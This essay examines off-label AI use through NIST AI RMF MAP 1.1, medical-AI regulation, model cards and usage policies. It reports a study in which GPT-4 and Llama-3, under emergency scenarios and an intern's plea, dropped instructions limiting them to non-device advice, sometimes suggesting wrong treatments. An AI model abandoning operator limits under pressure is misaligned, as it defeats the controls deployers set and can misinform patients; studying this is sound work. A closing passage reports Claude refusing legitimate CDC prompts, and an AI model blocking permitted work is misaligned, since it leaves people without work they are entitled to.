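# Off-label use of AI and MAP 1.1 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

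## What MAP 1.1 asks for, and why the setting matters

Off-label use of an AI system is use for a purpose, a group of people or a setting outside its documented intended use, whether or not it does harm. The intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which the developer designed, tested and documented the system. The term "off-label" comes from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug for a condition not on its label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses off-label use in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. One provision, MAP 1.1, calls on organisations to work out and write down what a system is for, who will use it and where.

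Off-label use differs from deliberate abuse in the user's intent. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account intends to steal. A teacher who marks essays with a customer-service chatbot wants fair marks, and harm results only if the chatbot cannot mark fairly. Off-label use also differs from failure within the intended use. If a program for reading chest X-rays misses a tumour on the kind of X-ray its developer tested it on, the program was still being used as intended, and the developer's test results should have led everyone to expect errors of that sort.

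Off-label use overlaps heavily with foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended use that a developer could reasonably have expected. For example, a company that offers a chatbot to the public should expect people to ask it about their health. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks and has no single intended use, so whether a particular use is off-label depends on what the developer chose to write down.

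### What changes when a system moves

In an invented example, a developer builds a program that analyses a recording of a person's cough and raises an alarm if they may have a certain lung disease. The developer tests it on patients at specialist lung clinics and documents that setting as the intended use. The program has a sensitivity of 90%, so it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, so it raises no alarm for 90% of people who do not. A haulage company then buys the program and runs it on job applicants. The company is now a deployer, an organisation that puts a system to use.

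The base rate, or the share of people who have the disease, is 20% among the clinic's patients and 2% among the applicants. For 10,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

| | Clinic patients | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 20 |
| People without the disease | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| False alarms | 800 | 980 |
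| All alarms | 2,600 | 1,160 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 15.5% |

The program itself has not changed, and it classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly in both columns, so a buyer who asks only for its accuracy will see no difference. For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *p*, the share of alarms that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). With these figures, an alarm multiplies the odds of disease by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4 in the clinic and from 1:49 to 9:49 among applicants. Below a base rate of 10%, most of this program's alarms are wrong.

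The sum assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they may well change. The clinic records its patients in a quiet room with one kind of microphone, while the applicants cough into their phones. Patients referred to a specialist are also likely to be sicker than applicants with the same disease, and more advanced cases may be easier to detect. Such a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) notes that training data may change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly". Even in the original clinic, conditions could come to differ from the documented ones over ten years of use without anyone deciding to change them.

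The two settings also use the output for different decisions. At the clinic, an alarm leads to a scan, which separates the 800 healthy people from the 1,800 ill ones. At the company, an alarm ends the application, so 980 healthy people lose a chance of a job, along with 180 whose illness might never have affected their driving.

The human check on the program also changes. A lung specialist can examine the patient, read the history and overrule the program, but a recruiter has no independent way to judge an alarm and so may trust it too much. If the developer's good results came from specialists working with the program, they are poor evidence of how well recruiters would do with it.

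Off-label use is not wrong in itself. A nurse in a village with no lung specialist might use the same program to decide whom to send on a long journey to hospital. This use is also off-label, and the base rate may be as low as among the applicants, but the program could still be better than guessing.

### MAP 1.1, element by element

NIST released the framework for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to the agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. It addresses organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI, which includes both the developer of the cough program and the haulage company. The main part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies across the other three. Map establishes the context in which a system will operate. Measure tests the system and tracks its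 risks, and Manage uses the results to respond to those risks. Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories, and MAP 1.1 is the first subcategory under Map.

MAP 1.1 begins with intended purposes. The cough program's purpose could be stated as "helps lung specialists decide whom to scan." If the program were described only by its capability, "detects lung disease," a haulage company could think it was meant for them too.

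MAP 1.1 next lists "potentially beneficial uses", which extend the record to uses the developer didn't plan. The village nurse's use would belong here. NIST sets no standard of evidence for these entries, so an organisation could list a use it only hopes will help alongside one it has tested.

The "context-specific laws, norms and expectations" depend on where the program is used. At the clinic they include medical confidentiality, and at the company they include whatever employment law provides about applicants' health. The next item in MAP 1.1 is the prospective settings of deployment. Because the settings are "prospective", a developer who takes the exercise seriously has to ask where the program is likely to be used, and employers are a plausible answer.

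NIST also lists considerations, including the types of users and their expectations. The specialist expects a prompt to look harder, while the recruiter expects a verdict. Another consideration is the positive and negative impacts on "individuals, communities, organizations, society, and the planet". This includes impacts on the job applicants, who never use the program. A third is the assumptions behind the system's purposes, uses and risks, and the limitations that follow from them. The base rate is one such assumption. If the developer records that the 69% figure assumes one patient in five has the disease, any buyer can recalculate it for a different base rate.

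The last consideration is "TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) and system metrics". NIST does not name a metric, so a developer could report overall accuracy under this heading, 90% in both places, and leave out the number that mattered.

### The Playbook, and where "off-label" appears

NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for the framework, and organisations may use as many or as few of them as they like. The chapter on the Map function, NIST's *Map*, bases its advice for MAP 1.1 on the premise that organisations should "expect broadly deployed AI tools to be reused, repurposed, and potentially misused". It therefore suggests that they work with human factors specialists to consider unanticipated purposes as well as intended ones. It also suggests defining the "expected and acceptable" context of use, meaning the people, task, surroundings and norms around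 the system in operation, and analysing the geography, time frame and culture of the intended setting or of conditions close to it.

NIST also advises organisations to trace how a change in a system's performance alters downstream decisions, such as how many candidates get a job interview. It advises them to decide whether the system will support a human decision or replace it, and to document who oversees the system. It also suggests asking whether a method without AI would produce more trustworthy results. For the haulage company, that method could have been an ordinary medical examination.

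The term "off-label" appears in the Playbook under MAP 1.5, the subcategory on risk tolerance (the level and type of risk an organisation is willing to accept), but not in MAP 1.1 or the Playbook's advice on it. Under MAP 1.5, NIST suggests that organisations review uses for "off-label" purposes, especially in settings they have deemed high-risk, and document their decisions, the trade-offs and the system's limitations. It also suggests documenting the answer to "What conditions and purposes are considered 'off-label' for system use?" The Core's introduction to the Map function covers a similar idea, listing "anticipating risks of the use of AI systems beyond intended use" among the benefits of gathering broad perspectives.

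NIST places off-label use under MAP 1.5, where an organisation weighs it against the risk it is willing to accept. This placement shows that NIST does not prohibit all use beyond what was intended, so the framework rules out neither the village nurse's use nor the haulage company's.

Four other provisions cover the information a deployer would need to weigh such a use. MAP 2.2 concerns a system's knowledge limits, meaning the conditions beyond which nobody has shown its output to be reliable, and how people may use and oversee that output. The Playbook's first suggestion under MAP 2.2 is to document the settings and conditions outside the intended use. Such documentation is arguably more useful to a buyer than a statement of purpose, because "not tested on people without symptoms" is harder to misread than "for use in lung clinics".

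Under MAP 3.3, organisations specify a targeted scope of application, and NIST prefers a narrow one. It contrasts a chatbot that gives templated answers along a fixed path with open-ended chatbots on the public internet, whose risks are hard to map because their tasks and surroundings vary so much. The advice is sound for the templated chatbot, but it mostly just describes the problem for a general-purpose model, which the developer sells for its breadth of uses.

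Under MEASURE 2.5, organisations are to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Under MEASURE 2.6, they should also show that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A cough program built to that standard might withhold a result for a recording made over the phone. This safeguard would not work against a change in the base rate, because a single recording doesn't show how many other applicants are ill.

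In July 2024, NIST added a separate Generative AI Profile for AI that produces text, images or other content. It lists four suggested actions under MAP 1.1. The first is to consider whether a system is for internal or external use, how broad its application is, whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a task), and what data sources it draws on. The second is to document the expected and acceptable context of use, including "observed usage patterns". These patterns matter because what people already do with a general-purpose model may be the best available guide to what they will do. The third action concerns plans for measuring risk and contains the first mention of off-label use under MAP 1.1, saying that the plans may cover "foreseeable misuse, abuse, and off-label use". The fourth deals with foreseeable illegal uses that go beyond what the organisation will tolerate.

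NIST thus lists off-label use separately from abuse and misuse, though it defines none of the three there and includes them only "as applicable". Later in the Profile, under MAP 4.1, it makes a stronger suggestion, that organisations should set up warning systems to detect when a generative system is being used in a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold. Such a system could catch off-label use by a deployer who never read the written intended use, provided the developer can see enough of how the system is being used.

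### Paper without a threshold

A sceptic might object that all of this only produces documents. The framework is voluntary, and the NIST Core lets organisations choose among the subcategories, so a company could skip MAP 1.1 and still describe itself as a user of the framework. The framework also sets no level of risk at which anyone must stop. Organisations set their own risk tolerance under MAP 1.5, and NIST suggests that they fix a maximum above which they will not deploy a system, but lets them choose it.

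The objection that mapping is mere paperwork is weaker, because NIST intends mapping to give an organisation enough knowledge of the context for an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. If the organisation goes ahead, testing follows, and it should keep mapping as the context, capabilities and risks change. The Playbook adds that such decisions should stay independent of stakeholders' financial or reputational interests, and that an organisation may consider a no-go where the risks are prohibitively difficult to map.

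Suppose the haulage company follows this advice and maps again because a new use is a new context. It finds the 2% base rate and learns that about five in six of the people it would turn away are healthy. It may well drop the plan, but it could also record that it accepts wrongful rejections, which harm the applicants, and go ahead without departing from the framework. Repeated mapping and a go/no-go decision can help an organisation find out whether its plan is bad, but they put little pressure on it to change the plan if it does not mind.

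Leaving the threshold out is defensible because the right figure depends on the decision. Alarms that are right 15.5% of the time may be good enough to justify a cheap, harmless second test, but they are nowhere near good enough to justify refusing someone a job. A single number for every sector would be wrong in most of them. Bodies that know one sector and have authority in it are better placed to set specific limits. In banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has moved in that direction. OCC (2026) gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, and its first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". That component covers some of the same ground as MAP 1.1, but with a supervisor doing the evaluating.

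The gap between organisations is harder to defend. NIST acknowledges that those in charge of one part of a system's life often can't fully see or control the others. The developer of the cough program can map the clinic thoroughly and publish the result, and the haulage company can still buy the program without reading it. MAP 2.2 calls for documentation good enough to help others decide, but documentation can't make them use it. Neither the Core nor the Playbook's chapter on mapping reports how often mapping has led to a no-go decision, so the case for the method rests on its logic, not on recorded results.

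### The revision ordered in 2025

The 2023 text is due to change. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as upcoming work in slides for its advisory committee in March 2026. In April, NIST released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, so it is still building on the existing framework. As of August 2026, NIST described the revised version as in progress, and the Playbook is to follow once the framework is done.

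NIST's publications since then use a new term for AI but don't include a new framework. US agencies have been instructed to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and in November a bulletin from NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against "SI systems". If the revised framework adopts the new term, the wording of MAP 1.1 will change, but its substance won't have to.

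The order gives little reason to change the wording of MAP 1.1, which mentions none of the listed subjects. The closest is "the planet", the last item in the list of those a system may affect, and a cautious editor might remove it. The order gives more reason to change GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2, which calls for "demographic diversity" among the people who establish the context. NIST says it wants varied teams because they bring out unspoken assumptions about what a system is for, so deleting those passages could affect how well organisations carry out MAP 1.1 even if its own wording stays the same.

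## Off-label use in medicine and of medical AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, which the label lists. Nothing prevents doctors from prescribing it for other, "off-label" uses, but pharmaceutical companies may not directly promote those uses (Dartmouth, 2006). Legal scholars have debated how far free-speech law permits that ban.

It makes sense to let doctors prescribe drugs off-label and to bar companies from advertising those uses. A patient may react badly to the approved drug, or may have tried every approved drug without success, and trial results that are five years away will come too late. But if companies could advertise untested uses, they would have little reason to pay for the tests.

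### Prescribing beyond the label

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, measured how often doctors use this freedom. They took 160 commonly prescribed drugs from a 2001 survey of US physicians and sorted each pairing of drug and diagnosis into approved uses, off-label uses with strong scientific support, and off-label uses with little or none. Off-label uses made up 21% of the total, or about 150 million in the year. The share was 46% for a group of heart drugs and 83% for gabapentin, an anticonvulsant. Of the off-label uses, 73% had little or no scientific support, so roughly 15% of all use of these drugs was off-label and poorly supported.

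Those figures don't measure harm to patients. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who started 151,305 drugs through primary care clinics between 2005 and 2009. It counted adverse drug events until the treatment stopped or the follow-up ended in 2010. The clinics' electronic record had a place for doctors to note how each treatment turned out and why they prescribed the drug, so the researchers could tell which uses were off-label.

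Adverse events occurred at a rate of 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for on-label use. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 1.44 after adjusting for other recorded differences (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.60). The unadjusted difference is modest in absolute terms, at about one extra event for every 116 years of off-label treatment.

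The increase was concentrated in off-label uses that lacked strong evidence. These had a rate of 21.7 per 10,000 person-months and a hazard ratio of 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) against on-label use. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the hazard ratio was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38). Eguale and colleagues describe that as the same risk as on-label use, which is a little too strong, because the interval is compatible with a risk from 12% lower to 38% higher. Still, the strength of the evidence for a use seems to matter more than whether the use appears on the label.

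Some of the difference may come from the patients. A commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* was not surprised by the findings, since people who receive off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable already. That vulnerability may be why companies left them out of the original trials. The Quebec study also counted harms without weighing them against benefits, so it cannot show that the patients would have been better off without the drugs.

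### An adult tool in a children's hospital

Doctors may use a medical device off-label too, once the FDA has allowed it onto the market. A law-review note, *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), criticises the agency for never considering what this means for devices that use AI.

Suppose a program that marks likely fractures on X-rays has been tested on adults and the FDA has cleared it for them. A children's hospital wants to use it at night, when a junior doctor reads the X-rays alone and the nearest pediatric radiologist is two hours away. Nobody sells a cleared program for children.

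The case for allowing it is that the junior doctor would otherwise have no program at all. Many fractures look similar at any age, so the program might well catch some that a tired doctor would miss. A children's version could take years, or never arrive if the developer expects too few sales to pay for the tests. Whitney and colleagues, who examined off-label use of AI in medical imaging, accept that such use can be medically and ethically problematic but warn that a complete ban could deprive patients of some of the benefit.

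The case against it is that children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends of the bones that show up as dark lines on an X-ray and can resemble breaks. A program trained only on adult X-rays may mark healthy bones as broken. It may also miss a break that runs through a growth plate, and a doctor who would otherwise have phoned the specialist could be reassured when nothing is marked. A doctor who gives a child an adult drug can start with a low dose and watch the patient, but a fracture program has no dose to adjust. The law-review note adds that because clinicians are not specialists in AI, they may be unable to make a fully informed decision about using it off-label.

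The hospital could settle part of this before anyone relies on the program by testing it on old X-rays of 100 children with confirmed fractures and 100 without. If the program found 90 of the 100 fractures, its true detection rate in such children would probably be between 83% and 94%. A test of that size would expose a program that fails badly on children, though it would reveal little about infants or rare injuries. The use would still be off-label, but the hospital would have some evidence of the program's accuracy on children.

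Whitney and colleagues favour this kind of forward-looking arrangement, in which developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility for making off-label use safe. Sharing makes sense for the test, since the developer knows what data went into the program and the hospital has the children's X-rays. It helps less after a missed fracture, when each party has a reason to blame another. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers are already lobbying the FDA to hold the makers of generative AI responsible, because makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That reasoning is persuasive for uses the maker has tested, but much less so when a hospital chooses a use outside the label.

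The label may not be based on much evidence either. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* describes an analysis of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared AI devices. Of the devices that public companies recalled, the majority had no clinical testing behind them. Recalled devices are a selected group, so this is weak evidence about the rest, but the hospital should probably ask how good the program's evidence is for adults before considering its use in children.

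### Chatbots and the word "intended"

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Most developers of general-purpose models state that their models are not for medical advice, so the FDA does not regulate those models (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*).

People still ask chatbots about their health. ECRI, a US non-profit that researches healthcare safety, ranked misuse of chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. EMARKETER also summarised a study that found disclaimers in 26% of models' answers to medical queries in 2022 and 1% in 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not by itself count as a disclaimer.

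Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep a model's advice within the limits for unregulated decision support. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as decision support tools that the FDA had not authorised as devices, for use in a doctor's office. The models were to support a professional's judgment without giving specific directives, above all in emergencies. The researchers first asked for advice on preventive care, then on an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran five scenarios five times each, which gave 25 responses per model to each request, and repeated everything with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from FDA guidance. The table gives the share of final responses that were device-like advice.

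| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instructions worked when little was at stake but failed in emergencies. The 48 examples made no difference to the overall emergency rates. After the intern's plea, the rate with the examples was lower for GPT-4 and higher for Llama-3, but these differences may be partly noise because the sample was so small. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

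Breaking the rule was not obviously wrong. Some of the device-like advice was to call an ambulance and give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and withholding it because of a model's regulatory status could have let someone die. But Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. Llama-3's suggestions included aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, an opioid overdose and a stroke. Aspirin does not treat the first two, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

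The study used FDA guidance from 2022. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets a 2016 law that excludes some software from the definition of a device. To qualify, according to the text that the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, software must meet four criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include analysing medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
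2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The fracture program fails the first criterion, so it is a device. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends stating the intended users and patients, describing the data behind the software, and reporting the results of validation studies so that doctors can judge how well the results apply to their own patients. This is close to what NIST asks for under MAP 1.1, but here the information helps determine whether a product is regulated as a device.

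The new guidance is looser in one respect. Software that gives a single recommendation can now avoid enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Previously, offering a list of options would have been safer for the maker. The change followed complaints that the 2022 version went beyond the law and held back innovation, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Time-critical advice remains outside the exemption. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry cannot check the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

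The exemption also does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers. The FDA says such software meets the definition of a device, although under other policies it may choose not to enforce the rules. A chatbot that tells a user what their rash is appears to fit this description, but the definition of a device depends on intended use, and the developer has said that medical advice is not an intended use.

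Some critics want regulators to judge an AI product by its function, whatever its disclaimer says. In *AI in Medicine*, Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, includes diagnosis from symptoms and that the FDA should therefore step in. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about models that act like therapists. The case is easier to make for a product sold for health than for a general-purpose model, because regulating general-purpose models by function could classify every model that can discuss a symptom as a medical device.

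In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which ranks risk by what the software does and by what happens if a user relies on a wrong answer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The FDA's paper is not draft guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away.

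### The AI Airlock workshop

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considered the same question at a workshop on 5 February 2026, as part of AI Airlock, its programme for exploring regulatory problems with real products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of delegates from companies, clinical practice, patient groups and elsewhere, and is not agency policy.

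The delegates discussed two products. TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, and its maker has registered it in the lowest-risk class of medical device. The company Numan presents its health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool rather than a medical device. Numan planned to have Nu explain users' blood test results, and delegates felt that interpreting an individual's medical data could make it a medical device. They also noted that whether advice is medical can depend on who receives it. A recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but it could become medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

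UK law decides whether a product is a medical device by the purpose the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. Delegates thought this insufficient where a model makes definite claims about someone's health, regardless of any disclaimer, and wanted the decision to depend on the product's actual function and risks. But they distinguished between "You have this disease", which would probably make a product a device, and "You may have this disease", which would not. That test looks weak, because a worried user may act the same way on either sentence and a developer could switch between them by changing a verb.

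Delegates preferred technical restrictions to disclaimers as a way to prevent off-label use. For example, a developer could limit a tool to predefined tasks or disable diagnostic answers in a product not meant for clinical use. The delegates recognized that if a regulated tool refuses a question, the patient can take it to a general-purpose chatbot that will answer. They proposed that unregulated models stop giving medical advice so that patients would rely on regulated sources. This assumes that a regulated source is available, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. Without an unregulated chatbot, someone who cannot get an appointment may have only a search engine or no source of advice at all.

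### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A drug label is useful because it shows which uses a maker has tested and a regulator has accepted, and a statement of an AI system's intended use can be useful in the same way. The Quebec study suggests that, for both drugs and AI systems, going beyond the stated uses is a reason to look for other evidence, and that if this evidence is strong, the lack of approval is a fairly weak reason to refuse.

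However, evidence about an AI system is harder to apply in another place or year. A gabapentin tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, so doctors elsewhere can learn from a trial in Quebec, even if their patients differ. The FDA noted in a summary on generative AI devices that these products may give different outputs for the same input and often depend on models that change rapidly. The children's hospital would have to repeat its test after an update to the fracture program, and a neighbouring hospital with different X-ray machines could not simply rely on the result. Developers can help by keeping a version fixed, but this is difficult when a device depends on another company's model. Covington reports that the FDA has asked what contracts or technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to changes in such models.

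The freedom to prescribe off-label also assumes a trained prescriber who can lose their licence. A doctor still uses the fracture program on the child's behalf, but a chatbot user has no such intermediary, and delegates at the MHRA workshop doubted that lay users would notice when a product went beyond its purpose. Medicines sold without a prescription may be a better comparison, because their buyers also decide alone. But a box of painkillers comes with a leaflet about that product's uses and doses, while a chatbot will discuss almost any illness.

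A professional's check can weaken over time. Delegates worried that doctors who found TORTUS accurate would stop checking its notes, and so would provide less protection as the program improved.

The biggest difference may be how much anyone can learn afterwards. Eguale and colleagues could compare uses because the clinics had recorded both the reason for each prescription and its outcome. A chatbot's developer may have the conversation, but the hospital has the record of what happened to the patient, and usually nobody connects the two. The MHRA notes that the UK's device regulations do not require makers to monitor a product after sale if it does not count as a medical device. The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale if the device is closely monitored afterwards, but this would not apply to a chatbot that falls outside the definition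 of a device.

Medicine was also slow to gather this kind of evidence. According to the Quebec study, published in 2016, there was no known earlier systematic investigation of the effects of off-label drug use in adults.

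## Stated limits on use: model cards, terms and law

Developers can state limits on an AI model's use in a document published with the model or in a contract with their customers. Most AI models are not medical devices, so no medical regulator reviews what their developers write about intended use. In the European Union, some of these statements also have legal consequences.

### The intended-use section of a model card

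*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model, partly to reduce the use of models in contexts that do not suit them. The proposed model card has nine sections, on topics such as training data, test results for different groups of people, and ethical considerations.

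The section on intended use has three parts. Under "primary intended uses", the developer states what the model is for and how general that task is. A plant-recognition model, for example, might cover plants worldwide or only those of the Pacific Northwest. Under "primary intended users", the developer says whether it built the model for hobbyists, businesses or someone else, which gives readers an idea of how well the model handles unusual inputs. Under "out-of-scope uses", the developer lists technology that people might confuse with the model, as well as related settings where they might try to use it. Mitchell and colleagues based this part on the warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). The developer can also recommend a better-suited model if one exists.

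Readers also need to know the intended use to interpret the test results. If a developer tested its model on plants of the Pacific Northwest and said so, a hiker in Spain can see that the accuracy figure does not cover Spanish plants. But Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the use as broadly as they like, so a developer could write only "labels images."

### CLIP, a model that nobody was supposed to deploy

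In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. It learned from pictures and captions, many from the internet. To classify a photograph, a user types a list of labels, and CLIP gives each label *i* a score *s*ᵢ. The probability of that label is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over every label on the list. The user can build a new classifier in minutes without training data.

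The probabilities CLIP assigns to a set of labels add up to 100% whatever the labels are. If a shop gives it only "customer" and "shoplifter", everyone who walks in gets some probability of being a shoplifter, and adding "delivery driver" changes the other two figures. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP describes a test in which the company sorted photographs of people into crime-related and animal categories. OpenAI found significant disparities by race and gender, which could shift with the choice of categories.

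Because CLIP's performance varied so much with the labels it was given, OpenAI put "any deployed use case of the model" out of scope, commercial or not. It advised against even image search in a constrained environment without first testing CLIP thoroughly on that kind of image with a fixed set of labels. It named AI researchers as the primary intended users and limited use to English, the only language in which it had evaluated the model.

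More testing could remove those limits, but OpenAI also ruled out surveillance and facial recognition "regardless of performance of the model". Its reason was the lack of testing norms and checks to ensure fair use.

As of August 2026, one version of CLIP had about 6.4 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Many of those downloads may be for research, and automated software can fetch the same file repeatedly. But companies also offer CLIP for practical work. NVIDIA lists it in a catalogue for tasks such as image classification and object detection, and Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, tells customers that they can deploy it commercially. OpenAI's MIT licence for CLIP does permit commercial use, although the company advised against deployment in a separate document. CLIP is also used well beyond research on image classification. Early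 versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, use the text half of CLIP to interpret prompts.

The Hugging Face card for PLIP, a relative of CLIP for pathology images, includes out-of-scope wording copied from CLIP's card. That warning was written for general photographs, so it is little help to a pathologist working with tissue slides.

OpenAI's card may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many organisations read it and chose something other than CLIP. A company that tests CLIP carefully on its own images with fixed labels has also done much of what OpenAI recommended, even though its deployment is off-label.

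### What developers fill in, and whether it matters

Few model cards are as explicit as CLIP's. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those repositories accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

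| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

For off-label use, the low figures for limitations and evaluation matter more than the figure for environmental impact, the section developers filled in least often. A buyer could learn from a typical card how the developer trained the model, but not where it fails. A keyword search may miss limitations that appear under another heading, so the true share of cards that state them could be somewhat higher. Of the cards with a section on use, 58.2% described the model's task, but only 8.1% discussed misapplications.

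*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer audit of 100 Hugging Face cards, reports a higher figure, with roughly 60% stating out-of-scope uses. This does not establish an improvement, because the sample is small and the method is different. The paper also lists the 60% figure among indicators that "fell below the 50% threshold", so one of those statements must be wrong.

Even a real rise might not mean that developers were thinking harder about limits. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental-impact sections appeared to come from automated tools. The template for machine-written cards in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the 2019 headings, including out-of-scope uses. A language model can write a plausible list of out-of-scope uses for almost any system, so the list is not evidence that anyone has tested the system's limits.

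There is very little evidence on whether cards change what people do. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards, in two batches, to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads over the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, close to the control group's 2.4%, and by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the 16 in the second. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads.

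The bigger problem is that the study counted downloads and not what people did with the models. A warning that works should turn some people away, so the extra downloads could mean that the cards worked as advertising. A better experiment would add out-of-scope statements to randomly chosen cards, then track what people used the models for. The lack of evidence extends beyond model cards. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most approaches to evaluating AI systems lack empirical evidence that they are usable or effective.

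### When a model is for everything

Better-maintained model cards would help little with a general-purpose model, because it has no single intended use to exceed. The template for machine-written cards allows "general-purpose tool" as a description. If a card gives only that description, no use is off-label, and a deployer learns nothing from the intended purposes documented under MAP 1.1.

One response is to document each deployment, because a deployer usually has a specific purpose. Kim and colleagues designed a process in which outside assessors interview the people involved with a system, from its leaders to the communities it affects, and examine its data and test results. They tried it on a tool that tags documents at a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The housing tool has a known population and informs a specific decision, so an assessor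 can ask whether it suits both. Two trials and six expert interviews are only early evidence that the process works. The process also wouldn't cover people who ask a chatbot about a rash, since no organisation has set up or documented that use.

Developers can also list prohibited uses of a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's usage policy for its general-purpose model Claude. Users agree not to use Claude for specified "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Unlike a model card, the policy is part of an agreement, so a customer who ignores it breaks that agreement. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

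Such restrictions can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners set up a more suitable arrangement. A list of prohibitions also leaves many uses that the developer has neither banned nor tested, which could easily include a teacher marking essays with a chatbot.

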